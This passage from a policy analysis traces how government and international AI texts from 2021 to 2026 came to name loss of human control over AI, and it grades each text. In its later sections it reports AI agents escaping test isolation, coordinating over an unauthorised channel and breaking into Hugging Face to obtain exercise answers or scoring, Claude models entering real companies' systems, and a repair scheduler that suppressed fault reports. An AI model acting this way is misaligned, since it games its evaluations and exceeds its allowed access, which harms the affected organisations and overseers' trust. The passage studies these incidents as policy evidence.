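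That sentence had substance, because the government also promised to assess long-term AI safety and to work with researchers on preventing "catastrophic risks". It credited its AI Council, an independent group of experts, with a key role in the strategy, but didn't say who had suggested this part. Popular culture had made the general fear familiar to politicians long before. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the United Nations whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators". Ritchie and colleagues note that no policy followed immediately.

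The events of 2023 are more likely to explain how loss of control went from a sentence near the end of a national strategy to a main subject of an international summit. This happened in stages, each with different causes.

- The decision to hold a summit came between the white paper and 7 June. ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and the meeting with company heads all came early enough. Hogarth's appointment did not, and the extinction statement was probably too late to do more than help with the announcement.
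- The choice of loss of control as a main subject came by 25 September. By then the taskforce had its new leader and researchers, and the government had consulted dozens of other experts.
- The softer wording came after 16 October, when other governments were negotiating the text.

Advances in AI capability could explain the decision to hold a summit, but they explain little about the later stages, when the leading model was still GPT-4. Expert influence cannot explain the summit decision if the experts are Hogarth's team, but it explains the choice of subject well. Advocacy could explain both, although the public letters asked for other things. Government interest could explain every stage, but this is weak evidence for it because governments always have interests.

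### A policy window

A joint explanation fits this sequence better than any of the four alone. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon proposed a model of this kind to explain why governments suddenly take up subjects they have ignored for years. In the model, people must come to see a condition as a problem, specialists must have a proposal ready, and the political moment must be right. When the three coincide, a "policy window" opens, and somebody who cares about the proposal must use it before it closes.

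In Britain, ChatGPT and GPT-4 made advanced AI look like a problem. Proposals already existed, including the Lords committee's proposal for a summit and researchers' ideas about alignment. Sunak backed them because he wanted Britain to have an international role in AI. Company heads, campaigners and advisers such as Clifford helped connect the problem, the proposals and Sunak's ambition.

At least two predictions follow from the model but not from the single explanations. One is that any of the three ingredients will achieve little without the others. The Lords committee's summit remained an idea for five years, and the 2021 strategy had no visible effect on other governments. In March 2023 the problem and the proposals both existed, but the government still classed the danger as a low-probability risk. These cases fit the prediction well, but they are also the ones that make the model attractive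 in the first place.

The other prediction is that officials in a hurry will adopt proposals that already exist, even if these don't match the event that alarmed people. ChatGPT's obvious faults in early 2023 were that it made things up and helped students cheat. It had not tried to escape anyone's control. If the wording of official texts had followed what models were doing, one would expect Britain to have held a summit on false information. Britain left that subject mostly to other bodies and organised its summit partly around a danger that researchers had been discussing for decades. GPT-4 may have made that danger more credible, as it did for Geoffrey Hinton, but the idea still had to exist beforehand.

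Kingdon's model adds less on what happens afterwards. It allows a subject to fall off the agenda while the problem remains, but the government-interest explanation does too, for the same reason. The model is also easy to misuse, because one can always say after the event that the political moment was right. Sunak had already been prime minister for five months when the white paper came out in March, so a defender of the model has to explain why the moment was not right until June.

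A fair test would define the political opening beforehand, for example as a leader or senior official who has publicly offered to sponsor work on the subject. If such an opening was necessary, an organisation that knew about the same models and research in 2023 but had no such sponsor would not have changed its text.

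## Which other official bodies changed their texts, and which did not

The OECD is close to being such an organisation. Its delegates knew about the same chatbots as everyone else in 2023 and were already due to review their 2019 principles after five years, but no head of government seems to have pressed them to write about losing control of AI. If AI capability alone decided the wording, they should have made much the same change as bodies whose sponsors pushed harder for it. The grades below use the same scale as those for the summit texts, from 0 (nothing on human control of AI) to 3 (a description of a system escaping control).

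### The OECD: a way to override a system

The OECD revised its Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it dropped the phrase "human-defined objectives" from its definition of an AI system. The responsible committee had approved the new definition on 16 October, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, so the change did not come from the summit's declaration.

The larger revision came in May 2024. The OECD (2024) now asks, under its safety principle, for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". Such mechanisms would have done little to help the power company, because nobody there knew there was anything to override.

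This text scores 1, as the 2019 text did. "Undesired behaviour" fairly describes what a misaligned system does, so there is a case for 2, but the phrase also describes what a system with a simple fault does.

In *Evolving with innovation*, the OECD gives rapid advances in general-purpose and generative AI as the background to the 2024 update, as the capability explanation predicts. But only one of the seven aims it lists for the update is about overriding systems, and the first is about misinformation. Digital Policy Alert compared the two versions and found new wording on false information in both the safety and human rights principles. So the delegates saw the same technical advance that had made Britain worry about losing control, but much of what they added was about false information.

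### The American texts: from 3 down to 1

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It defines "dual-use foundation models" partly by whether they could help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The order scores a 3, and Biden did not need another government's consent to sign it.

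The order also assigned work to the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST already had a general framework for managing AI risks, from January 2023, which lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, privacy and fairness. The framework recommends being able to shut down systems that stray from what people intended, but it gets a 1 because goal alignment isn't one of the seven characteristics. In response to the order, NIST (2024) prepared four drafts, one of which was a generative AI companion to the framework.

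The companion document mentioned misalignment in its draft of April 2024 but not in its final version of July 2024. JD Supra's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* reproduces the risks in the draft. One of them, "Human-AI Configuration", included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems", so the draft scores 2. In the final version, as *Expanded Vocabulary Research* (2026) quotes it, the same entry covers people's aversion to algorithms, their overreliance on AI and their "emotional entanglement" with it. This returns the score to 1.

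The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a non-profit that has worked on alignment for two decades, had instead asked NIST to make misalignment a risk category of its own. It conceded that current systems lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment a serious danger, but expected the danger to grow as systems gained them. Anderljung (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, had already sent NIST comments about the models defined in Biden's order.

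No public record seems to explain the deletion. The most likely reason is NIST's rule about evidence. In a passage reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, NIST separates empirically demonstrated risks from those that are "more speculative", and its final document concentrates on the demonstrated ones. Another possible reason is that misaligned goals fit poorly in a category about how people interact with machines.

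The expert-group explanation may account for part of this, since NIST's public working group had 2,500 members, according to CIO Dive, and a few alignment researchers would hardly have stood out. But NIST also housed the new US AI Safety Institute, whose *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) came out in the same month and deals with people misusing models. The institute had plenty of specialists, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, so what it wrote about depended on more than who worked there.

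In the same period, American diplomats worked with many other governments on two texts that both get a 1. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a US-drafted resolution on AI. The resolution supports human oversight, for example by having people review automated decisions, but doesn't name loss of control. In May the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, adopted a convention on AI that the United States had helped negotiate. The convention requires "oversight" suited to the context and the risks.

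One administration therefore contributed to texts that scored 3, 2 and 1 within nine months, while the leading models were GPT-4 and others closely related to it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, when models were considerably stronger.

### The EU's warning came from elsewhere

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The proposal repeated the OECD's phrase "human-defined objectives" and required human oversight of high-risk systems, including some kind of stop button, so it scores a 1. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, but negotiators added one before the EU adopted the act in June 2024.

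The new language on control is in a recital, an explanatory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110*, "international approaches" have identified a need to watch for risks from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second quoted phrase appears word for word in the Bletchley Declaration, and the phrase before it, about intentional misuse, is nearly the same in both texts.

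Most of the recital's remaining risks come from the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published on 30 October 2023. The code lists weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, bias, threats to democracy, and chain reactions that could affect "an entire city". The recital lists these in the same order. In the weapons entry, both texts also omit the comma between "design" and "acquisition" in the phrase "development, design acquisition, or use", an error that two groups of drafters would be unlikely to make independently.

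The G7 had also borrowed, from the voluntary commitments by seven AI companies that the White House announced in July 2023. Those commitments contained a similar list, which already included models' capacity to "self-replicate". So a concern that testers and companies were discussing in early 2023 reached European law within about a year, through the White House commitments and then the G7 text.

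The G7 code is hard to grade, but a 2 seems about right. It lists the risk of a model copying itself, which is an action by the model, and Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* took this entry as a tacit endorsement of fears about humanity's survival. Yet the code contains nothing about alignment or about people losing control, and a model might copy itself because its owner told it to. The code's mention of "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards" does not justify a 3, because "AI actors" is the OECD's term for the people and organisations that build or run AI.

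The recital also gets a 2, because it names the problem of control but does not describe a system escaping control. The act's definition of AI has also changed, following the OECD's new one, and another recital explains that a system's objectives "may be different from the intended purpose". This is very close to the fault in the repair scheduler, but it may only mean that people often use a model for something other than what its makers trained it to do. Either way, the EU didn't turn the remark into a requirement.

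### Why copied texts count for less

The AI Act's negotiators largely reused the Bletchley Declaration and the G7 code for their wording on loss of control, so the Act should not count as a third occasion on which officials looked at the new models and decided that control was a problem. Any accident in the earlier wording would have passed into the Act. If British diplomats had agreed on a different phrase at the end of October 2023, EU law would probably now contain that phrase, even though the models would have been the same.

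The statistician Francis Galton raised this difficulty in the 1880s about a comparison of marriage customs across several hundred societies. If neighbouring peoples had borrowed a custom from one another, they were not separate pieces of evidence about what causes it. Social scientists still call this Galton's problem.

International texts normally borrow from existing ones. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* notes that the G7 code builds on its members' existing policies, and the Council of Europe took its definition of AI from the OECD. The EU had signed the Bletchley Declaration and takes part in the G7, so Recital 110 partly repeats the EU's own earlier statements.

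Copied wording is still evidence about the people who copied it, because they could have left it out. The OECD's delegates had six months to adopt the Bletchley phrase and didn't. NIST's staff had the executive order to work from, put similar wording in a draft, and then removed it. So the AI Act shows that EU negotiators found the phrase acceptable in a law, but it is little evidence of whether GPT-4 had persuaded them that the phrase was true.

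### A code that experts wrote

The EU went further in July 2025 with a voluntary code of practice that explains how makers of general-purpose models can comply with the act. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) will often require signatories to use at least the best methods available, unless they can conclusively rule out a systemic risk with less advanced ones.

The code, which clearly scores a 3, requires every signatory with a sufficiently capable model to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. The *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template that METR published for companies, follows the code's wording and defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists misalignment, deception, "resistance to goal modification" and power-seeking among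 the possible sources.

This is some of the best evidence for the expert-group explanation. Independent experts drafted the safety chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Nitarshan Rajkumar, a researcher who had joined Britain's science ministry before the Bletchley summit. They were working on it in February 2025, when governments left loss of control out of the Paris statement. But the experts were also adding detail to a law that already mentioned control and self-replication. They turned that mention into a duty to assess the risk, and it is hard to know what they would have done without it.

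### China's yearly editions

China's AI safety framework is the closest to an independent case, because its wording doesn't come from the Bletchley Declaration or the G7. But China signed that declaration, and its experts read much of the same research.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee under China's internet regulator, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The last risk it lists is that AI could one day acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and start "attempting to seize control from humans". According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), this was the first explicit scenario of its kind in a Chinese AI safety framework. The framework scores 3. Its remedies are much less detailed, and the table that matches risks to technical countermeasures offers only "high-efficient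 emergency management and control measures" in important sectors.

The second edition, of September 2025, says more about both the danger and the response. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports the committee's warning that AI might make a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence and then compete with people for control. The committee also made preventing loss of control a governing principle. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to new remedies, such as "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. The grade is again 3, so it does not reflect how much the text had grown.

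An appendix to the second edition is more relevant to the 2019 omission because it lists fundamental principles for trustworthy AI, like the European and OECD lists. Human control comes first, and Jiang reports that the list also requires "value alignment". None of the other revised lists discussed here has a similar requirement.

"Value alignment" may not be the property that was missing in 2019, however. Sheehan and Singer write that control over politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. The term could therefore mean that a model gives approved answers, and a repair scheduler that met that standard could still turn down its sensors.

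Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of "loss of control" for AI in Chinese writing. The committee used the phrase in 2024 for ordinary failures in sectors such as finance and energy, and in 2025 for weapons knowledge reaching people who might misuse it. Counting the phrase would have overstated the alarm in these texts, so the grades are based on whether a text describes AI seizing control.

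Chinese officials say they revised the text because AI had become more capable. According to Jiang, the 2025 preface mentions breakthroughs "beyond expectation", such as models that reason step by step. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites longer planning and better use of tools. It also adds a risk that the committee had not listed in 2024, that models deceive testers, refuse instructions or break rules to complete a task. This is rather like the repair scheduler, and unlike the scenario of a self-aware machine.

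So China's series is the best case for the capability explanation, but China also signed the Paris statement in February 2025 and the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, and neither mentions control. Sheehan and Singer argue that the framework is mainly for Chinese regulators and developers. The committee released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, and the following week China's government took a plan for spreading AI through the world economy to the United Nations. The government evidently used different texts for its engineers and its diplomats.

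### What separates the texts

The table covers ten texts. The column on form shows whether each text includes a list of risks, because most of the new wording was added to these lists.

| Text | Date | What it covers | List of AI risks? | Who settled the wording | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | October 2023 | AI in general, with a definition of dangerous models | Yes, in the definition | One government | 3 |
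| G7 code | October 2023 | The most advanced AI | Yes | Seven governments and the EU | 2 |
| UN resolution | March 2024 | Civilian AI in general | No | All UN members | 1 |
| OECD principles, revised | May 2024 | AI in general | No | OECD members | 1 |
| Council of Europe convention | May 2024 | AI in general | No | 46 members and other negotiating countries | 1 |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | AI in general, with a chapter on general-purpose models | Yes, for general-purpose models | EU governments and the European Parliament | 2 |
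| NIST profile | July 2024 | Generative AI | Yes | One agency | 1 |
| Chinese framework 1.0 | September 2024 | AI in general | Yes | One national committee | 3 |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | The most capable general-purpose models (safety chapter) | Yes | Independent experts | 3 |
| Chinese framework 2.0 | September 2025 | AI in general | Yes | A national committee and partners | 3 |

Which countries took part is a poor guide to a text's grade. American officials contributed to six of the ten texts, and those six have every grade from 1 to 3. The share of safety specialists is a better guide at the top of the range, where the EU code is, but nobody has counted the specialists for most of the other texts. The US AI Safety Institute's draft also shows that specialists can write about something else when their assignment is narrower.

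Whether a body had a mandate to deal with the most capable models accounts for the scores fairly well. The executive order's definition, the G7 code, the EU's new chapter and the code of practice all concern such models, and all score 2 or 3. The OECD, the UN and the Council of Europe wrote about AI in general and scored 1. This is roughly what the capability explanation predicts. But the Chinese committee also wrote about AI in general, and it scored 3 both times.

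A text's form matches its score in nine of the ten cases. Every text that scores 2 or 3 contains a list of risks, and the three without one all score 1. The exception is NIST's profile, which lists risks but scores below 2, though even its draft included misalignment. The pattern arises because drafters can add a risk to a list in one line, whereas adding a required property means that the maker of every X-ray sorter and credit checker has to show that the system has it, and no standard test for goal alignment exists. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the AI Act product safety legislation at heart, and a product rule is of little use if nobody can check compliance with it.

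The number of parties that had to agree fits the scores almost as well. The texts that scored 3 mostly came from one government, one committee and its partners, or a group of experts, while the three broadest negotiations produced texts that scored 1. But the ministers' text at Seoul scored 3 with 28 signatories, so this pattern should not be given too much weight.

Ten texts are too few to show which of these features matters. They come from only eight bodies, several of which copied from one another or answered to the same governments, so the number of separate decisions may be closer to five. They are also prominent texts rather than a random sample, and small groups drafted most of the lists of risks. Raising or lowering one grade by one step would change the ranking of the explanations.

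The AI Act allows a cleaner comparison, because the same people negotiated all of it in the same months, with the same AI models in mind. They added the Bletchley phrase to the list of risks for general-purpose models. The requirements for high-risk systems, which go back to the European expert group's 2019 list, still don't include goal alignment. Different negotiators or different models therefore can't explain why the two parts of the law differ.

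## Why the language returned in autumn 2026

Seven months passed between the New Delhi Declaration and the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Much less changed in those months than in the year before the Bletchley summit. Models kept improving, as they had for years. Yoshua Bengio still chaired the international safety report, and Donald Trump was still US president. The most obvious new fact was that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests run by the agents' developers. The return of the language is therefore a second test of the four explanations, and in some ways a cleaner one because fewer things changed.

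### Agents that got out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. It had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Between 9 and 13 July the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform where developers share AI models, as France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, recounts in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026).

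Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to a summary from an Argentine defence university (FIE-UNDEF, *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*).

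Barrot writes that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their exercise. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score them. Either way, the agents were pursuing a good score by means their testers hadn't intended, much as the power company's repair scheduler pursued a low count of fault reports.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own. It had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet, and they entered real companies' systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide anything. These cases are less clear than OpenAI's, since a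 model that believes its testers' false account may still be trying to do what they asked.

METR wanted independent researchers to investigate such incidents routinely. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the researchers would find out whether the agents had deceived people or would have done anything worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. This is close to an inspection of goal alignment, though it would happen only after something had gone wrong.

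### A dinner in Rovaniemi

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control on 21 September, as national leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Neither country had been among the 28 at Bletchley.

The idea had come up only a week earlier, at a dinner of European leaders in Rovaniemi, in northern Finland, according to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026). The planned subject of the dinner was the Arctic. Støre and Stubb agreed to lead, and a week of hurried phone calls to other governments followed. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the plan when Støre spoke to him, and Støre set off for Canada to discuss it with the prime minister, Mark Carney.

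Støre explained his reasons before the Call came out, so his account is more useful than a later recollection. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (16 September 2026), he said he found it very thought-provoking that the heads of three of the largest American AI companies were warning about developments in their own businesses, and that this was why he was in close contact with colleagues abroad. He added that governments would have intervened if the heads of three arms manufacturers had said they were losing control of their products.

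The article also mentions an appeal by more than 1,000 American AI workers to slow down, and a post by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. It doesn't mention Hugging Face or any other break-in.

*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), from the office of the President of Finland, gives a similar account. It cites recent warnings from researchers, other experts and the company heads, as well as Guterres's view that uncontrolled AI is one of three existential risks facing humanity. It asks governments to share reports of serious safety incidents but doesn't describe any.

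In the Call itself, however, the leaders mention the incidents before the warnings. The sentence on AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems" is in the third paragraph of the version published by the President of Finland. In the fourth, the leaders write that scientists and executives fear development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks".

There are at least two ways to reconcile these accounts. The incidents may have alarmed the company heads, who then alarmed Støre. Or the warnings alone may have persuaded Støre, and he and Stubb added the incidents because they would better persuade the 18 other governments and the European Commission. A government can dismiss a forecast of disaster more easily than a break-in that the company responsible has admitted. The first draft of the Call would help settle this, especially if it lacked the third paragraph.

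Støre also needed less persuading than some leaders. In an earlier speech to researchers in Oslo (Norwegian Government, *Opening address by the Prime Minister at the Cutting Edge AI seminar*), he had named control as one of the things a government has to think about.

### From the Security Council to Paris

France, which held the presidency of the UN Security Council that month, took the subject to the council two days after the Call came out. Barrot writes that France asked for the meeting because of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, which happened even though both companies had promised to make their models more secure. He invited Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face to speak.

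Altman told the council, "We could lose control of the future to AI," according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei asked governments to set common standards for testing models for both misuse and loss of control. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments couldn't ignore these warnings "because they are right".

The United States and China objected for different reasons. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control did not justify constraining AI with a new structure of global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against countries "banding together" in a clique and forcing others to take sides, and recommended open-source models. His objection was about who would be in charge of the rules, which is compatible with agreeing that loss of control was a problem.

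The G7, which France chaired in 2026, was also working on the subject. Digi.no quotes Støre as saying in September that the G7 was developing ideas for the next step, and that an agreement there would bring in the United States. The declaration from Macron's November meeting, which the Government of the Netherlands published in full, lists a "G7 Evian AI meeting" among the preparatory efforts but doesn't describe it. France had scheduled the G7's annual summit at Evian for June. If the phrase refers to that summit, France was discussing AI with its allies before the July break-in, and the incidents may have sped up work that had already begun.

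Macron held the November meeting on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes the meeting as part of a series called Global Tech Thinkers. Macron wrote afterwards that AI was advancing very quickly and that "as we have already seen, this poses real risks to our collective security" (translation from Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*).

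The declaration cites the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control, so the incidents influenced it at least indirectly, although it doesn't describe them. The incidents probably also explain why it covers reporting "AI control incidents" and shutting down models during training and internal use. A government thinking only about public chatbots would have had less reason to include models that a company was still testing.

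### France in 2025 and 2026

France also hosted the February 2025 summit, whose statement contained nothing on loss of control. Macron was president and Barrot foreign minister both times, and the same American administration opposed new global rules both times. So neither a new French president nor a friendlier White House can explain why the wording changed.

France also remained interested in growth. In November 2025 Macron opened a Paris conference called Adopt AI. The November 2026 declaration begins with AI's economic, scientific and social promise, and its signatories say they want to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". Three weeks later, Macron's office announced a public-private programme for European research on "sovereign" AI (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026) and, the same day, published a call for European technological leadership and competitiveness. By then France was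 treating safety as a condition for getting people to use AI, which is roughly how Rishi Sunak had presented safety to investors in 2023.

In 2025 France invited much of the world to discuss five broad topics, and may have hoped the United States would sign the resulting text. Its 2026 meeting was much smaller, dealt with the safety of the most advanced models, and went ahead without an American signature. A text on AI safety is more likely to mention loss of control than a text on AI in general.

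But France chose the subject of the 2026 meeting, and the incidents are the most likely reason. France had taken them to the Security Council by September, and one of them had hit a partly French company. Barrot's account deserves somewhat less weight because he was writing about his own initiative five weeks afterwards, but he told the council at the time that countries must regulate AI as they had regulated the atom.

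A cyberattack in October is a possible alternative cause. Open Magazine reports that France accused Iran of sabotaging the refrigeration at about 700 supermarket sites, which Barrot called the first large-scale act of cyber sabotage on French soil. The attack may well have made French officials keener on a declaration about security, but it came after the Security Council meeting, and an attack ordered by people doesn't explain a phrase about "model misalignment".

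France didn't sign the Call for Control, even though it was about to raise the incidents the Call addressed at the Security Council. It may have preferred to work through the G7 or wanted a declaration of its own. It probably didn't object to the language on control, since it later praised the Call.

### Misbehaviour or capability

The people behind these texts gave different reasons for acting.

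| Who acted in 2026 | What they did | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Støre, 16 September | Contacted other leaders | Company heads' warnings |
| Stubb's office, 21 September | Launched the Call with Norway | Warnings from researchers, experts and company heads |
| 22 leaders, 21 September | Signed the Call | Break-ins by AI systems, followed by the warnings |
| Barrot, 23 September | Brought AI to the Security Council | The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents |
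| Macron, 9 November | Hosted the Paris meeting | Rapid progress and risks that people had "already seen" |

Capability matters in all of these. Weaker agents could not have broken into Hugging Face, and the warnings were largely about how fast models were improving. But METR's time horizon grew about 180-fold between Bletchley and the February summit in New Delhi, while the language on control disappeared. By November 2026 it had only about doubled again. That doubling is unlikely to have persuaded governments by itself when the previous seven had not.

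Observed misbehaviour explains the timing better, and it also explains the change in tense. At Seoul in 2024, ministers wrote that models might evade human oversight, whereas in the Call leaders reported what AI systems had done. None of the rival causes would have produced the Call's sentence without the incidents, so it comes close to passing a smoking-gun test. The test doesn't cover the decision to issue a Call, for which Støre gave another reason.

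Governments also do not need to see models misbehave before they name loss of control. They named it at Bletchley, when testers had found GPT-4 "ineffective" at acting on its own. A popular product and an ambitious host government were enough then. By 2026 officials had used chatbots for years, and it may have taken a more alarming event to get their attention. The capability explanation works better here if official texts follow what officials notice than if they follow what models can do.

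One of the investigators called the July attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). If governments respond mainly to warning shots, their texts will tend to describe dangers that have already appeared. A system that misbehaved unnoticed, as the repair scheduler did at first, would not prompt them to change the wording.

### Campaigners and company heads

The best evidence for the advocacy explanation is Støre's interview. He said, as a head of government and within days of the idea for the Call, that other people's warnings had led him to contact foreign leaders. Nothing as direct is known about Sunak's decision in 2023.

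But the people he credited were company heads, and it is harder to see what part campaigners played. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched at the General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. Prominent scientists backed it, but the New Delhi Declaration, issued five months later, did not mention risk. Neither text of autumn 2026 uses the phrase "red lines". The nearest match is the Call's proposal for an international institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but governments had discussed thresholds since Seoul.

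Other campaigns came too late or asked for something else. The group PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street on 16 September, according to Eriksen (2026) in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, but the leaders' dinner had already taken place. Aguirre (2026) called for licences for AI companies, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to AI systems that improve themselves in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, the Future of Life Institute's response to that week's events. The leaders had asked for none of these measures, only for mandatory testing and independent evaluation. Years of campaigning may still have made the subject familiar enough to come up at dinner, but such an effect would leave few traces in the wording.

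The timing also counts against a new expert group as the explanation, at least for the origin of the Call. Aguirre reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face attack, but the warning came on the same day as the Call.

Company heads had warned governments before, and several signed the extinction statement in 2023, but Norway launched nothing comparable to the Call then. By September 2026 their warnings were more specific. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Revheim-Rafaelsen and Aas, 2026) reports that Amodei had called for slower development, with support from Altman and from Elon Musk of xAI. A company head who calls for a slowdown after the company's own models have broken into somebody's computers is describing what happened as well as arguing for a policy, so the effects of the warnings and the incidents can't be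 fully separated.

The companies may also have acted out of self-interest, since common rules would bind their competitors and a declaration without penalties carries little risk for its signatories. That could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Paris text, but not why Norway and Finland, which have no comparable companies to protect, wanted one.

### A text without the break-ins

A smaller group of willing governments could probably have written most of the Call even if no incident had occurred. Its demand that AI stay under "human direction, oversight and control" doesn't depend on a break-in, and governments had already agreed on stronger language at Seoul. Without its third paragraph, the Call would score 1 or 2 instead of 3 on the scale used for the declarations.

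The signatories also had reason to name the danger and little to lose by doing so. Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, told the public broadcaster NRK that countries had little choice but diplomacy when a few companies in a few countries led the research. Eriksen reports a more critical view from Malcolm Langford, a law professor in Oslo, who said politicians needed to show they were acting, although they knew they had no power over American companies. Both remarks describe governments that would share the harm from a runaway system but had little control over its makers.

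But those interests existed in February too. Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore were among the governments that signed the New Delhi Declaration and then the Call, and they could have issued a separate statement on control at any time in between. A willing group also does not guarantee such language, since the ten countries and the EU that issued the 2024 Seoul Declaration left it out.

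Like India, Støre wanted as many signatures as he could get, but he and Stubb started with the subject of loss of control instead of starting with a summit, as India had. This helps explain how the language survived once somebody had proposed it, but not why somebody proposed it in September. That was mostly because of the incidents and the warnings.

A harder test is due in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would make controlling AI central to the discussions. If the G20's leaders name loss of control, the phrase's return did not depend on the absence of American and Chinese signatures. If Britain asks for the phrase and the final text omits it, the drafts should show which countries refused.
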